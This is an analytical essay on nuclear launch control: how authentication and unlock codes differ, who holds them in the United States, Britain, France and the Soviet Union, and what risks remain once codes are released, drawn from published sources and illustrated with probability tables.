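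A land-based missile crew must also open a safe before it can launch, because the safe in its control centre holds the launch keys as well as the sealed authenticators. But the two officers can open it themselves, without waiting for a combination from outside. Unlike the submarine's safe, it keeps the keys only from people who are not in the crew.

It is unclear how the submarine's safe could allow selective unlocking. Once the combination opens the safe, the officers have the key for every missile the submarine can fire. Yet Blair and colleagues include submarines when they say that a selective code allows crews to fire only certain missiles. Either the submarine's launch equipment has a further coded lock, which they do not describe, or only the crew's orders limit the strike to the missiles that the president chose.

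## What each code can and cannot do alone

In his 2010 Arms Control Wonk article, Jeffrey Lewis distinguishes the authority to launch a nuclear weapon from the ability to launch one. An authentication code is evidence of authority, but it does not change the state of any machine. An unlock code provides the ability to launch, whether or not anyone has a good reason to do so.

In *The Finger on the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) apply the same contrast to all nine nuclear-armed countries. In most of them, and perhaps all, the people with the legal authority to order a launch far outrank the people who can carry one out. The American president is an extreme case. In November 1973 Richard Nixon told a group of congressmen that he could pick up the telephone in his office and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. That was a fair description of his authority, but the call would have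 gone to officers, who would have had to launch the missiles.

Kurtz (2024) writes in *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?* that the president has no code to enter into a device and is in essence "asking" the military to start a nuclear war. Kurtz, who runs the Air Force's nuclear studies department in New Mexico, finds this reassuring because he trusts officers to refuse an illegal order. His evidence for that trust is rather thin, because he cites three senior officials who left the Trump administration unhappy, but none of them left over a launch order.

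### Four combinations of codes

Suppose the lock on a launch system is closed, and enough officers are present with their keys to cast the necessary launch votes. Their options depend on which valid codes they have received, and their choice among those options depends on their attitude. A willing crew wants to fire whether or not the order is genuine, and an unwilling crew refuses in either case. A dutiful crew, the kind the military tries to select, fires on a genuine order and not otherwise.

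| Valid codes received | Willing crew | Dutiful crew | Unwilling crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Can fire | Fires | Can fire, but no code can make it |
| Authentication code only | Cannot fire | Has a reason to fire, but cannot | Cannot fire |
| Unlock code only | Can fire | Can fire, but has no sufficient reason | Can fire, but no code can make it |
| Neither | Cannot fire | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |

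A willing crew does not care whether the order is genuine, so better authentication would not stop it, but withholding the unlock code would. A dutiful crew needs both codes, so withholding either one prevents a launch. No code can make an unwilling crew launch. Commanders might get around its refusal by using other crews' launch votes or an airborne crew, but they would then be relying on other people.

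A working unlock code is some evidence that the sender belongs to the command, because few other people should have it. But a crew that accepted it as proof would be making a mistake, because a forger would then need to steal only one secret instead of two.

If the lock is already open, every crew is in the same position as one that has received the unlock code.

### Loss, theft and delay

When an authentication code goes missing, people may find another way to decide whether an order is genuine, because a person makes the check. An officer at the Pentagon might recognise the president's voice, for example, though accepting that would presumably break the rules. A missing unlock code leaves the weapon locked, however certain everyone is that the president wants to use it. Fixing the problem would probably take longer too, since technicians would have to reset every lock that accepts the lost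 code.

A stolen authentication code is most useful to someone who can send a convincing message, perhaps from far away. With the code from a crew's sealed authenticator, he might deceive the dutiful crew into trying to launch, but they would fail without the unlock code. The president's card would be less useful to him. According to CBS News' *Oops! Did Pres. Clinton Misplace Nuclear Codes?*, it would probably be meaningless to anyone but the president and a few other top officials. A stolen unlock code is most dangerous in the hands of people close to the weapon, especially the crew, who already have everything else they need.

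If the unlock code is late, a crew with a genuine order has to let the launch time pass. That could ruin a retaliatory strike, which threatens the "always" half of the always/never rule, but it cannot cause an unauthorised strike. A late authentication code can also ruin a retaliatory strike, and if the weapons are already unlocked, it threatens the "never" half as well, because the crew can launch without waiting for the code. Officers who believed that their country was under attack might be tempted to do so.

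### President Clinton's missing card

Bill Clinton's lost card is the best-known case of a president without an authentication code. General Hugh Shelton, in *Did President Clinton or One of His Aides Lose the Nuclear Codes?*, dates the loss to around 2000, when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A Defense Department official had to inspect the codes at the White House every 30 days and replace them every four months. An aide told one official that Clinton had the codes but was in an urgent meeting, and a different official heard the same excuse the next month. When the codes were due to be replaced, the aide had no idea where the old set was, and it had been missing for months.

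Robert Patterson, one of the officers who carried Clinton's nuclear football, says a similar loss happened in 1998 and blames the president himself. Shelton thinks the two accounts may describe the same incident.

Shelton writes that without the president's codes, the United States could not have launched a pre-emptive strike, or retaliated even after confirming that a thousand missiles were on their way. Lewis replies that a group of senior officials could still have ordered a strike, though they would have exceeded their authority and he considers a conspiracy on that scale virtually unthinkable. He suspects that Shelton confused the president's authority with Strategic Command's ability. The president does not hold the codes that unlock weapons, and Lewis says the system's designers wanted to avoid such dependence on one small card.

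Lewis is right about the equipment. Losing the card affected neither the crews' sealed authenticators nor the unlock codes, so the command could still have sent a message that passed every check a crew could make. Nobody noticed the loss for months, which also suggests that no machine depended on the card.

But Shelton has a point about time. Lewis accepts that without the president's code it would be very hard to convince the next people down the chain that an order was lawful. Shelton says his staff issued replacement codes "within minutes". That is quick enough on an ordinary day, but a president who wanted to fire before incoming missiles landed would have less than ten minutes to decide. Without his card, Clinton might well have been unable to launch in time. Submarines could still have retaliated later, once he or a successor had a new code.

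Shelton's account also conflicts with Knight-Boyle's report that the president's code changes every day. Shelton was responsible for the system, but he describes how it worked about 25 years ago, so the practice may have changed. If the code still changes only every four months, a daily change cannot explain why crews carry a different code from the president's. Lewis's own reason, that a crew with the president's code could impersonate him, would still apply.

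### British submarines without an outside lock

British missile submarines reportedly authenticate launch orders but need no unlock code from outside. Gower writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that the system has no permissive action links, "either physical or electronic", and that each submarine therefore sails with all the information it needs to launch. Rear Admiral John Gower, who commanded two submarines and later oversaw policy on nuclear command and control at the Ministry of Defence, knows the secret arrangements but used only public information in this paper.

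The reason is what the British call the "last resort". Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine. The commander may open it only after a long series of checks leads him to conclude that an attack has destroyed the government. According to Lewis and Tertrais, officials have offered prime ministers four options for the letter: fire, do not fire, use your own judgement, or place yourself under allied command. An instruction to fire would be useless if the missiles needed a code from London, because there might be nobody left to send it.

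In less extreme circumstances, the prime minister authenticates a firing message, and two operators handle it at every stage. On board, two officers authenticate it, neither of them the captain, according to Gower. They decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material that match those officers used in the prime minister's presence. The captain and the executive officer then open a safe to get the firing trigger. The crew can apparently open this safe without outside help, unlike the one on an American submarine.

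A British crew on patrol is therefore always like a crew that has an unlock code but no valid order. A dutiful crew will not fire without an order, but nothing outside the submarine can stop a crew that is willing to.

The Ministry of Defence has defended this arrangement by pointing to the number of people a launch requires. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) quotes its statement that the submarine's command would have to be satisfied that the prime minister had given the order, and that a launch takes a coordinated effort by "key individuals" from a crew of 150. The ministry said that safeguards like permissive action links "are not relevant" for that reason. This is a good argument that a rogue captain could not launch alone, but it is less convincing against a group that includes all the key individuals, and the ministry did not say how many there are.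 The US Navy also used to rely on the number of people involved, but added an outside control in the 1990s.

AFP reports that in the United States, Russia and France, unlike in Britain, the head of government must give an officer a permissive action link code. This is wrong for at least the United States, where the president does not have such a code.

Official statements about coded locks on British nuclear weapons are rare. Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament, shows that Lord Kennet asked whether Britain's American-made Trident missiles would have coded control devices or permissive action links. The government declined to discuss details and said only that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent". *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a government guide issued in August 2026, uses the same phrase and adds that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons,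 but it does not mention coded locks. Allison, in the UK Defence Journal article *Britain has full operational control over Trident*, says that there are no permissive action links and no need for external codes. Lewis and Tertrais also leave Britain out of their list of countries known to have such controls. The sources agree, but the clearest official statement is almost 20 years old, and the government could have changed the system since without saying so.

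Britain may soon have nuclear forces under two kinds of control. It is buying at least 12 F-35A jets that could carry American nuclear bombs in a crisis, and the UK government says the bombs would remain under American control. If the bombs have permissive action links, British pilots would need a code from the Americans to use them, while British submarine crews would need no code from anyone to make their missiles work.

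### Both codes in one message

The table of four combinations includes cases where one code arrives without the other, but in a real American launch order both would normally arrive together in the emergency action message. Lewis and Tertrais agree with Knight-Boyle on this, but they rely partly on the same Bloomberg reconstruction.

Whoever drafts the launch message needs access to the authentication code to convince the crew and to the unlock codes to make the weapons work. The officers who challenge the president must also be able to recognise the correct response. So when a launch order goes out, the command centre has access to all the secrets the order requires.

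The overlap is clearest on Trident submarines. Strategic Command holds both a matching copy of each submarine's sealed authenticator and the combination to the submarine's safe. Lewis explains that the captain previously had access to the combination, so the change took an unlock code away from the crew but gave it to the command that also holds the authentication code.

The separation still provides a check in two places, between the president and the command and between the command and the launch crew. The president can prove his identity but cannot unlock or fire a weapon himself. The command can authenticate an order and unlock the weapons, but it normally needs a crew to turn the keys, and the crew cannot unlock the weapons until the command sends the code. The airborne crews who can launch land-based missiles by radio are an exception, since they serve as both command post and launch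 crew. Inside the command centre, however, there may be no separation.

The crew cannot use its sealed authenticator to tell whether the president gave the order or officers at the command wrote it without hearing from him, because the codes would match either way. A dutiful crew that received such an order would have both codes and would fire. This could happen only if enough commanders agreed to exploit their access, which they might never do.

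The Department of Defense's handbook says that crews need a code from outside to unlock a weapon. Lewis and Tertrais write instead that the unlock codes are on sealed cards, kept both at Strategic Command and "in the units". That would weaken the separation further, because a crew could get its unlock code by opening a packet. But this is probably a slip, since it conflicts with the handbook and the source they cite, Lewis's 2010 article, describes only authentication codes on such cards.

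Backup command posts make the problem larger by adding places where the same people can obtain both kinds of code. Shelton describes backup sites and "backups for the backups", some underground and others in the air. The crew of an aircraft that only relays a finished message does not need to know what is in it, but the staff of any post that can replace the Pentagon centre and draft a complete order must be able to obtain both codes. Having more posts also makes it more likely that an order will get through after an attack.

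Within each centre, the military could give one team control of the authentication codes and another control of the unlock codes, with neither able to open the other's safe. The two-person rule presumably prevents any single officer from drafting an order alone, but it does not separate the codes if both officers have access to both sets. Public sources do not describe how the Americans arrange this.

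The Soviet Union seems to have divided the command itself. Lewis and Tertrais quote Bruce Blair's summary that the president and the defence minister had the right to use nuclear weapons, while the chief of the General Staff and the relevant commanders-in-chief "together had the ability". As an extra check, the forces had to receive one code from the General Staff and a different one from the commanders. This rule lasted until at least the early 1990s. If each kept its code secret from the other, neither the General Staff nor the commanders could have completed an order alone.

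## Why different custodians hold the two kinds of code

The Soviet rule divided the ability to launch between two groups of senior commanders. The American land-based missile force makes further divisions lower down, among the people who make, carry, install and use the codes. Outsiders can follow these divisions in some detail because the Air Force publishes its nuclear safety rules. The main rules are in the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), or Air Force Instruction 91-114, which covers the Minuteman III missile. A December 2024 amendment dealt only with how units report violations, and Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (April 2026) still refers units to the instruction.

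### From the code maker to the launch crew

The National Security Agency reportedly makes both the president's card and the sealed authenticators. One of the two officers in a launch control centre may normally sleep on duty, but both must stay awake whenever the container that holds the authenticators is unlocked.

An unlock code takes more preparation because a machine has to recognise it. Someone must set the equipment to accept a particular code, and someone must keep that code until an order comes. Strategic Command has a computer that processes codes for each squadron, and each missile wing (the unit that runs a missile base) has its own computer. Before the wing prepares any code materials, its computer must confirm the check numbers that Strategic Command's computer calculated. A check number is a short figure calculated from a long set of data, so a mismatch points to an error or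 alteration.

The wing's code specialists, known as the codes flight, then take over. Park's *The Code to Nuclear Security* reports that the codes flight at Malmstrom Air Force Base receives codes from Strategic Command and makes sure that they go into the control centres and missiles correctly. It handles launch codes, communication codes and inhibit codes, which other crews can send to stop a launch. Some codes are physical objects rather than digital data.

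Before technicians mount the section that carries a missile's warhead, they must put an operational code into the missile's decoder and compare the resulting verification number with the wing computer's. They must remove or isolate that section before they take the code out.

It is less clear who keeps the unlock codes themselves. The Air Force has special custodians for a class of documents it labels USWAC-401. These custodians face restrictions that last until the universal unlock code, which the Air Force calls the "worldwide" code, expires, so the documents apparently concern that code. Nobody may store the documents in a launch control centre.

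| Step | Sealed authenticator | Unlock code |
|---|---|---|
| Making | National Security Agency | Strategic Command, with the wing's codes flight |
| Storage before an order | Strategic Command has one card and the launch crew has its twin | Command posts and special custodians, apparently outside the control centres |
| Carrying | Unclear | Courier teams |
| Loading | None, since people compare the cards | The codes flight sets the equipment to recognise the code |
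| Use | The crew compares its card with the message | The crew enters the code from the message |

Other units supply the rest of what a missile needs. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, a separate squadron produces the target data, and Strategic Command's missile control branch makes master copies of the software in the current encryption key. But the codes flight and the launch crews belong to the same wing, so they have the same commander.

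### Who may know what

Under paragraph 10.1 of the missile safety rules, no individual, and no team that carries or installs codes, may have access at one time to any combination of codes and coding devices that reveals the information needed to enable or launch a nuclear weapon. This applies even if each item would be harmless on its own. The paragraph does not mention authenticators, so it is not quite a ban on holding an authentication code together with an unlock code.

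The Air Force also restricts where people can go once they know a code. Anyone who has had access to the current operational codes, or to the code computers while they were preparing those codes, needs an escort in any control centre or missile site that contains operational codes. When a visitor is in a control centre, both crew members must stay awake. The only exception is for a few of the crew's own commanders, provided they do not know the current universal or selective unlock codes and have not seen the Air Force's studies of unauthorised launch.

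The strictest rule about people is in the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Airborne Launch Control System* (Instruction 91-117, 2022), which covers the aircraft crews who can launch land-based missiles by radio. A custodian of USWAC-401 documents cannot also serve on one of these crews. A crew member who wants to become a custodian must first give up his certification to launch. A custodian who wants to join a crew must wait until the current universal unlock code expires, even if he has handed back the documents, presumably because he might remember what was in them.

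The airborne crews also use a cryptographic key that comes in two halves. Only one half may be on board during a flight unless someone has loaded the key into the aircraft's code equipment. After loading it, the crew must secure the equipment with two locks, and nobody may know both combinations.

The value of splitting a key depends on how it is done, which the Air Force does not explain. Take a four-digit code, 4827. If one person gets 48 and another gets 27, each has only 100 possibilities left to try, compared with 10,000 for someone who knows nothing. A better method is to pick a random number, say 9150, and give it to the first person. The second person gets the number that must be added to it, digit by digit and ignoring carries, to make the code:

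9150 + 5777 → 4827

The first digits, for example, are 9 and 5, which add up to 14, so the code starts with 4. Neither number alone contains any information about the code. Someone who has only 9150 still faces all 10,000 possible codes, because each one corresponds to a different second number. Two people who pool their numbers get the code at once under either method.

### The odds of losing both codes

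The simplest argument for separate custody is that a thief who steals one secret should not be able to start a nuclear attack. Suppose he has a 1 per cent chance of stealing the authentication code in a given year, and a 1 per cent chance of stealing the unlock code. (These figures are only for illustration.) If the two thefts are independent, so that success in one makes success in the other no more likely, his chance of getting both is

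0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01 per cent. A single secret with the same protection would be 100 times more likely to fall into his hands.

Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that some shared weakness exposes both codes together. One officer might have access to both, for example. The total becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.010099

or about 1 per cent, which is no better than having one secret. The 0.99 is the chance that the shared weakness does not expose the codes, in which case the thief still has to steal them one at a time.

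| Chance that a shared weakness exposes both codes | Total chance of losing both |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.01% |

Even a shared weakness of one in a thousand multiplies the total risk by 11. Improving the locks on each secret does little to reduce the risk from a shared weakness. If the Air Force halved both of the separate risks but left a shared weakness of 1 per cent, the total would still be about 1 per cent.

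The posts that can draft a complete launch order are one such weakness in the American system. Another is that the same programme screens everyone involved, so a flaw in it could let in both an untrustworthy custodian and an untrustworthy launch officer. The separation still helps, because many thieves would get nowhere near a command centre. But multiplying the two risks makes the arrangement look much safer than it is.

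Some Air Force rules seem designed to keep safeguards from sharing a weakness. An airborne launch aircraft may not stand alert on the ground at a base with an active missile wing, or where crews are preparing bombers' nuclear weapons, so someone who got into one of those bases would not also find the aircraft there. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) bars the people who store and account for tamper-evident seals from installing them. Otherwise a dishonest installer could break a seal and take a replacement.

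Multiplying the two chances is also valid only if the thief needs both codes. If the crew is already willing to fire, he needs only the unlock code, which he has a 1 per cent chance of getting. The protection against a disloyal crew comes from having someone outside the crew hold the unlock code, regardless of who holds the authentication code.

### Keeping knowledge away from the equipment

A launch crew has the keys but not the unlock code, while a custodian in an office hundreds of miles away may know the code but has no launch key. As long as the two stay apart, neither has everything needed to launch.

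The codes flight is an exception to the principle because its members must both handle code materials and go to the missiles to install the codes. The Air Force therefore limits what each of them can learn. A team of two must control any device that contains an operational code in readable form until the code is overwritten, destroyed or replaced. A similar rule applies to the number used to check the memory of a missile's guidance computer. Anyone who has had access to the expected number for a particular missile may not enter its site until the missile's own computer has produced the number and someone has verified it.

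Like the two-person rule, these precautions work best against one person acting alone. A custodian and a launch officer who trusted each other could get around them by talking. Separate custody would still make their conspiracy harder, because they would first have to find each other, and anyone they approached might report them. They would also have to act before the code expired.

In an emergency, a commander may deviate from a specific safety rule and report it as soon as practical, and the Air Force counts hostile acts and combat as emergencies. Read literally, this would let a commander set aside the ban on combined holdings and the rules for visitors when a country might most want them followed. The commander may not waive the requirement for a valid, authenticated order before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. But that requirement, too, is only an instruction to people, and a crew that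 had the unlock code could disobey it.

Keeping unlock codes away from the base is a much stronger protection than telling people on the base not to look at them. A commander can excuse his crew from that rule, but he cannot give them a code he does not have.

### Codes that might not arrive

A launch crew has to be able to check an order without help. If the crew had to ask headquarters whether a message was genuine, it would need a way to check the reply, and headquarters might no longer exist. By contrast, the crew doesn't need the unlock code until it receives an order, and whoever sends the order can include the code.

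The most serious objection to this arrangement is that the code might never come. An attacker who destroyed the leadership and its command posts could leave hundreds of undamaged missiles that nobody could unlock. Rocha (2024), in *Les systèmes de commandement, contrôle et communications nucléaires (NC3)*, recalls that strategists on both sides of the Atlantic worried throughout the Cold War about a disarming first strike, and particularly about the vulnerability of command systems. A leader who fears such a strike may feel that he has to use his weapons before he loses them. Locks that depend on distant codes could add to that pressure, because an attack on the command system might leave him unable to use the missiles that survived.

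In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver distinguished between two approaches to this problem. Under assertive control, political leaders restrict the weapons so that nobody can use them without permission. Under delegative control, they give military commanders more freedom so that the weapons will still work in a war. Remote unlock codes are clearly assertive control, while the British submarines that carry everything they need to launch are closer to delegative control.

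Part of the answer is that a missile crew without an order should not fire anyway. If an attack stops both the order and the unlock code, the lack of a code has changed nothing for a dutiful crew. This is a good reason for sending both codes in one message. Suppose that any message has a 1 per cent chance of failing to arrive. If the authentication code and the unlock code travelled separately and failed independently, the chance that at least one would go missing is

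1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199

or about 2 per cent. In a single message, they fail together 1 per cent of the time. Independence therefore helps against theft, where the thief needs both codes, but hurts delivery, where the crew needs both. The designers of the American system seem to have chosen reliable delivery, at the price of bringing the codes together in the places that draft the message.

This does not help if the president or a successor survives but every post that holds the unlock codes is lost. The survivor could give a lawful order, but the missiles would stay locked. Keeping copies in more places would reduce that risk but create more opportunities for theft. Suppose each post has an even chance of surviving an attack and a 0.1 per cent chance each year of leaking the code, and that the posts survive or leak independently.

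| Posts with a copy | Chance that none survives | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |

Increasing the number of posts that hold copies from one to five cuts the chance of total loss by 47 percentage points and adds less than half a point to the yearly risk of a leak. After that the gains shrink quickly. This comparison slightly favours extra copies, because the risk of a leak continues every year and the attack may never happen. Over 50 years, five posts would have about a 22 per cent chance of at least one leak. A good reason to change codes often is that a leaked code would be useful only until it expired.

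The United States carries some copies of its unlock codes on airborne launch aircraft. Before an aircraft on alert takes off, its crew must have proper control of the unlock documents and a complete cryptographic key. An attack on fixed command posts would therefore not necessarily destroy every unlock code. In normal times the underground crews block the aircraft's access to the missiles, and they can lift the block only when their emergency procedures authorise it.

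Carrying the unlock documents on the aircraft gives up much of the separation. A small crew then has within reach both the documents and the equipment to send launch commands, a combination that separate custody is supposed to prevent. The two locks, the divided key and the ban on serving as custodian and crew member at the same time look like an attempt to restore some of that separation. They probably work fairly well against one disloyal person but would do much less against a whole crew.

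The underground force has its own way of moving codes forward as the danger of war grows. If only one control centre can monitor a group of missiles and stop them from launching, technicians must clear the launch codes from its equipment and fit a launch panel that can only send the inhibit command. Panels with working launch codes stay at the main base. At a set level of readiness, higher headquarters can have them taken to the control centre. The Air Force makes up for moving the codes closer to the weapons by requiring two full crews to be on duty together at the centre, and all four officers are responsible for authenticating an order before either crew tries to enable or launch a missile.

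Distant custody seems worth the risk for the American land-based force because it has airborne crews as a backup and submarines could retaliate later. A country with one command post and a few missiles would have a harder choice. The objection becomes more serious in a crisis. The Air Force's rules reflect this by allowing codes to be moved closer to the weapons at that point, just as people become tired, frightened and hurried.

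### Changing one code and not the other

Separate codes are also easier to replace. When President Clinton's card went missing, officials could issue a new code without touching any missiles. Changing unlock codes is slow physical work. During a change in a squadron, the Air Force allows a launch control centre to store, in a sealed case, a spare launch panel that already contains operational codes. If the Air Force suspects that someone has compromised a code in a squadron, both officers in an affected control centre must stay awake. Frequent changes limit how long a stolen code works, but each change involves couriers, installers and temporary storage, which give more people a chance to steal one.

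This argument supports having different codes, but not necessarily having different people hold them, since a single office could keep two unrelated codes and replace either one. Separate custodians help when a custodian leaks the codes. If a dishonest officer had access to both kinds of code, his superiors could trust neither, but if he had access only to unlock codes, they would have to replace just those.

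### Government control in France

France has a separate system, which French law calls "government control", for checking that its nuclear forces remain under the president's control. The president has the power to order their use, according to Chemins de mémoire's *La subordination du militaire au politique* (2023). The president also decides how the forces are organised and equipped, through a special council on nuclear weapons described in the Ministère des Armées' *La dissuasion nucléaire française*.

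The Bulletin officiel des armées' *Décret n° 2007-1107 relatif à l'inspection des armements nucléaires* (2007) put three kinds of government control into the defence code:

- Control of engagement guarantees that the president can use the nuclear forces at any time, and that nobody can use them without an order from him or a lawful successor.
- Control of conformity guarantees that the forces' operational posture follows his directives.
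- Control of integrity guarantees that the weapons and their supporting equipment are intact, and that they are safe from hostile acts and breaches of secrecy.

The first of these puts the always/never requirement into law, with both halves in one article. The decree makes an inspector of nuclear weapons responsible for verifying all three. He is a general who reports directly to the president and keeps the prime minister informed. For engagement and conformity, he alone has a direct and permanent power to inspect the organisation, procedures, technical devices and communication links. For integrity, he can look into any organisation that helps to build or maintain the equipment, and he receives other inspectors' reports. Officials must also consult him when they design the control systems.

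The gendarmerie, an armed force whose general purpose is to enforce the law, also has a role. The Gendarmerie nationale quotes an article of the defence code under which it contributes to "the control and security of nuclear weapons". The article does not specify how control and security differ in practice. A special unit, the Gendarmerie de la sécurité des armements nucléaires, does this work, and a budget report from the Assemblée nationale credits it with 50 years of service to government control and the security of the weapons.

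These provisions do not establish who holds an unlock code. The prime minister sets out the detailed arrangements in an unpublished order. IRSEM's *Articles et documents sur la dissuasion nucléaire* (2025) includes an older essay in which a French political scientist wrote that only the head of state can transmit the "engagement codes". The phrase does not make clear whether the codes prove his identity, unlock the weapons or do both. If they unlock the weapons, AFP was right about France, and the French president holds an unlock code, which the American president does not.

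The French system differs most clearly from the American missile force in who answers to whom. An American wing commander commands both the officers who would launch the missiles and the specialists who load the codes, though he gets the codes from Strategic Command. In France, the general who checks the controls is outside the operating forces, and their commanders cannot order him to overlook a fault. He is independent of the military but not of the president, whom he serves directly. As an inspector, he can discover and report that a safeguard has stopped working, but the decree does not give him a code to withhold or any power to stop a launch.

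## What remains of the separation after unlock codes are released

Withholding unlock codes from a launch crew restrains the crew only until the command releases the codes. A launch order names a strike plan and a time, and is finished once the crew has carried it out, but the unlock code sent in the same message keeps working until somebody changes it.

Blair and colleagues base an argument about limited nuclear war on this difference. They say the American system concentrates on preventing unauthorised use before the president's first order, and that the danger grows once crews have carried out that order.

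### From a few missiles to all of them

In one example, Russian forces fighting NATO fire a few low-yield nuclear weapons to change conditions on the battlefield. The US president orders a limited reply. He needs to release only a selective unlock code, which unlocks the chosen missiles.

However, the president has reasons to release more codes. A missile might fail to launch, its warhead might malfunction, or an urgent new target might appear while the crews are preparing. He could therefore send codes for a backup strike, with instructions on whether the crews must wait for further permission. If they do not need to wait, nobody has to authenticate the president again before the second strike. A submarine can pause after firing one missile and resume later without repeating its whole checklist.

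Unreliable missiles alone would not justify releasing many codes. Suppose, for illustration, that each missile has an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. Firing two at the same target raises the chance to 96 per cent, and firing three raises it to 99.2 per cent, so two spares are plenty.

The command has reason to release far more if it fears losing contact. The president may be out of reach in the helicopter, or an attack may kill him and his successors. Enemy missiles might be heading for the American silos while the communication links are down. Planners also reassign the remaining missiles after a limited strike, so nobody can be sure in advance which ones will be needed for a later order. The command would deal with all these problems at once by broadcasting the universal unlock code to every launch crew and command post.

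According to Blair and colleagues, once the unlock codes had been broadcast, Strategic Command and the Pentagon centre could order further strikes that the president had not authorised, and crews could launch without an order from anyone. The command centres could already misuse the codes they hold on any day, so the broadcast would mainly make another order less surprising to crews who knew that a nuclear war had started. It would change what the crews themselves could do much more, because they would have the unlock code for every missile they control.

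Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, according to Blair's earlier article for the Arms Control Association. The government withdrew most of that authority at the end of the Cold War because it could weaken civilian control. A president who released the universal code in a hurry would give even more people the ability to launch, perhaps without meaning to delegate authority.

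Blair and colleagues do not show that a president would do this. The Air Force's safety rules confirm that a universal code exists, but the plans for releasing it are secret, and the article cites no exercise in which anyone released it.

### Two votes from five crews

Blair and colleagues point out that ten people control a squadron of 50 missiles and that two "votes" are enough to launch. Each vote takes a whole two-officer crew, so a launch from underground needs at least four officers. The second vote could also come from an airborne command post, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*.

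Before the command releases any unlock code, the ten officers could not launch a missile even if they all acted together. After it releases the universal code, any two of the five two-officer crews could launch. The other three crews might be able to stop them with an inhibit command, but there is no public account of how such a contest would end.

The two-vote rule still provides some protection. Suppose each crew has the same small chance of launching without a proper order, and the crews decide independently. Five crews form ten possible pairs, so the risk for the squadron is about ten times the square of that chance. The last column covers all nine Minuteman squadrons.

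| Chance for one crew | At least two crews in a given squadron | At least two crews in any squadron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.009% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 8% | 53% |

The rule protects very well against a rare rogue crew but very little against anything that affects many crews at once, such as a garbled message or a rumour that Washington has been destroyed. Blair and colleagues say they do not suspect that there are madmen in the chain of command, and that simple miscommunication could be enough. A president is most likely to release the universal code when communications are already failing.

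Once a submarine crew has the combination to the safe that holds the fire-control key, it needs no vote from anyone outside the boat, and the main barrier left is the number of people on board who must take part. Putting the key back in the safe would achieve little, because the crew would still know the combination. If the safe is the only lock that needs an outside code, an order to fire one missile makes all the others on board usable. That matters for limited war because one of the American weapons best suited to it, the low-yield W76-2 warhead, is carried on submarine missiles.

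Blair and colleagues leave aircraft out of their argument, and the argument is probably weaker there. A bomber carries far fewer weapons than a missile squadron controls, and it eventually has to land, after which other people can take charge of any weapons still on board.

### Taking the codes back

If the fighting stops, the president will want the remaining weapons locked again. Blair and colleagues write that the National Security Agency would have to issue new codes and that people would have to carry them and the associated equipment to every missile base and submarine. They estimate that a code change often takes a full day at a missile base. Some submarines would need days or weeks to return to port.

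Relocking the land-based missiles would probably have taken more than a day by the method that Booher (2004) describes in *Updating The Code For Doomsday*, an account of the yearly code change at Minot Air Force Base. Code controllers received the new codes from Strategic Command over a fibre-optic link and copied them onto equipment for others to take into the field. Launch crews swapped components in their control centres while maintenance teams, with armed escorts, opened the silos and changed the codes there. Each squadron took a week. Post (2024), in *90 MXG completes ICU II*, reports that crews at another base completed ten silos a day, a rate that would have relocked only a fifth of a squadron in a day. The Air Force may have a faster emergency procedure that it does not describe, but a war could also make the roads to the silos unusable.

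The Air Force has since replaced this method. On 27 August 2024 it announced that the whole Minuteman force had completed its first remote code change (Noffsinger, 2024, *20AF completes first NAF-wide Remote Code Change*). Launch crews now transmit the new codes from their control centres, so maintenance teams no longer have to visit each silo. The work takes two missile officers one eight-hour alert, according to Robertson in *Missile wings conduct remote code change with ICU II*.

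The Air Force also says that the new method saves 75 days of "open site time" a year. This is the total time, added up across all silos, that they no longer have to stand open, when an intruder would have the best chance of getting in. Noffsinger also gives the saving as 1,800 hours (75 times 24), or four hours for each of 450 silos. The figure may be a forecast, because Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Boeing Delivers Improved Security Systems for ICBM Launch Codes* had already quoted it from budget documents when the first units were arriving.

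For the argument about limited war, the eight hours matter more than the 75 days. Cutting the code change from a week to eight hours is an improvement, and it makes the estimate by Blair and colleagues out of date for land-based missiles. But a crew with an unlock code can fire in about two minutes, so eight hours still leaves the missiles usable for a long time. The annual change is also planned and done in peacetime, with new codes ready and every link working.

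A more awkward problem is that launch crews, the people the lock is supposed to restrain, carry out the remote change, though perhaps only one loyal crew per squadron would have to cooperate. Under the old method, a technician at the silo could install a new code even if the crew underground objected. The remote method also does nothing for submarines, where the problem was worst to begin with.

Silos also have a simpler safeguard that needs no new code. Maintenance workers can turn a key in a safety switch that stops a launch command from igniting the missile's first stage, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015) explains. Workers would have to visit every silo to do this, though, and the silos are at least three miles apart.

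### Narrower codes, expiry and automatic relocking

It would be better to have less to take back, so the military could prepare more selective codes, each covering one small strike and a couple of spare missiles. The spares would deal with mechanical failures quite well, but such codes would not help a president who expects to lose contact and cannot predict what he will need.

An unlock code could also expire. If the locks closed again after 12 hours, the permission would end even on a submarine that nobody could reach. But the submarine might be out of reach because an attack had destroyed the government, which is when a retaliatory force is supposed to work. A lock cannot distinguish that from a broken antenna, so its designers must decide in advance whether it closes when no message comes. If it does, an enemy gains by cutting communications and waiting, but if it doesn't, a crew that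 has lost contact can keep firing.

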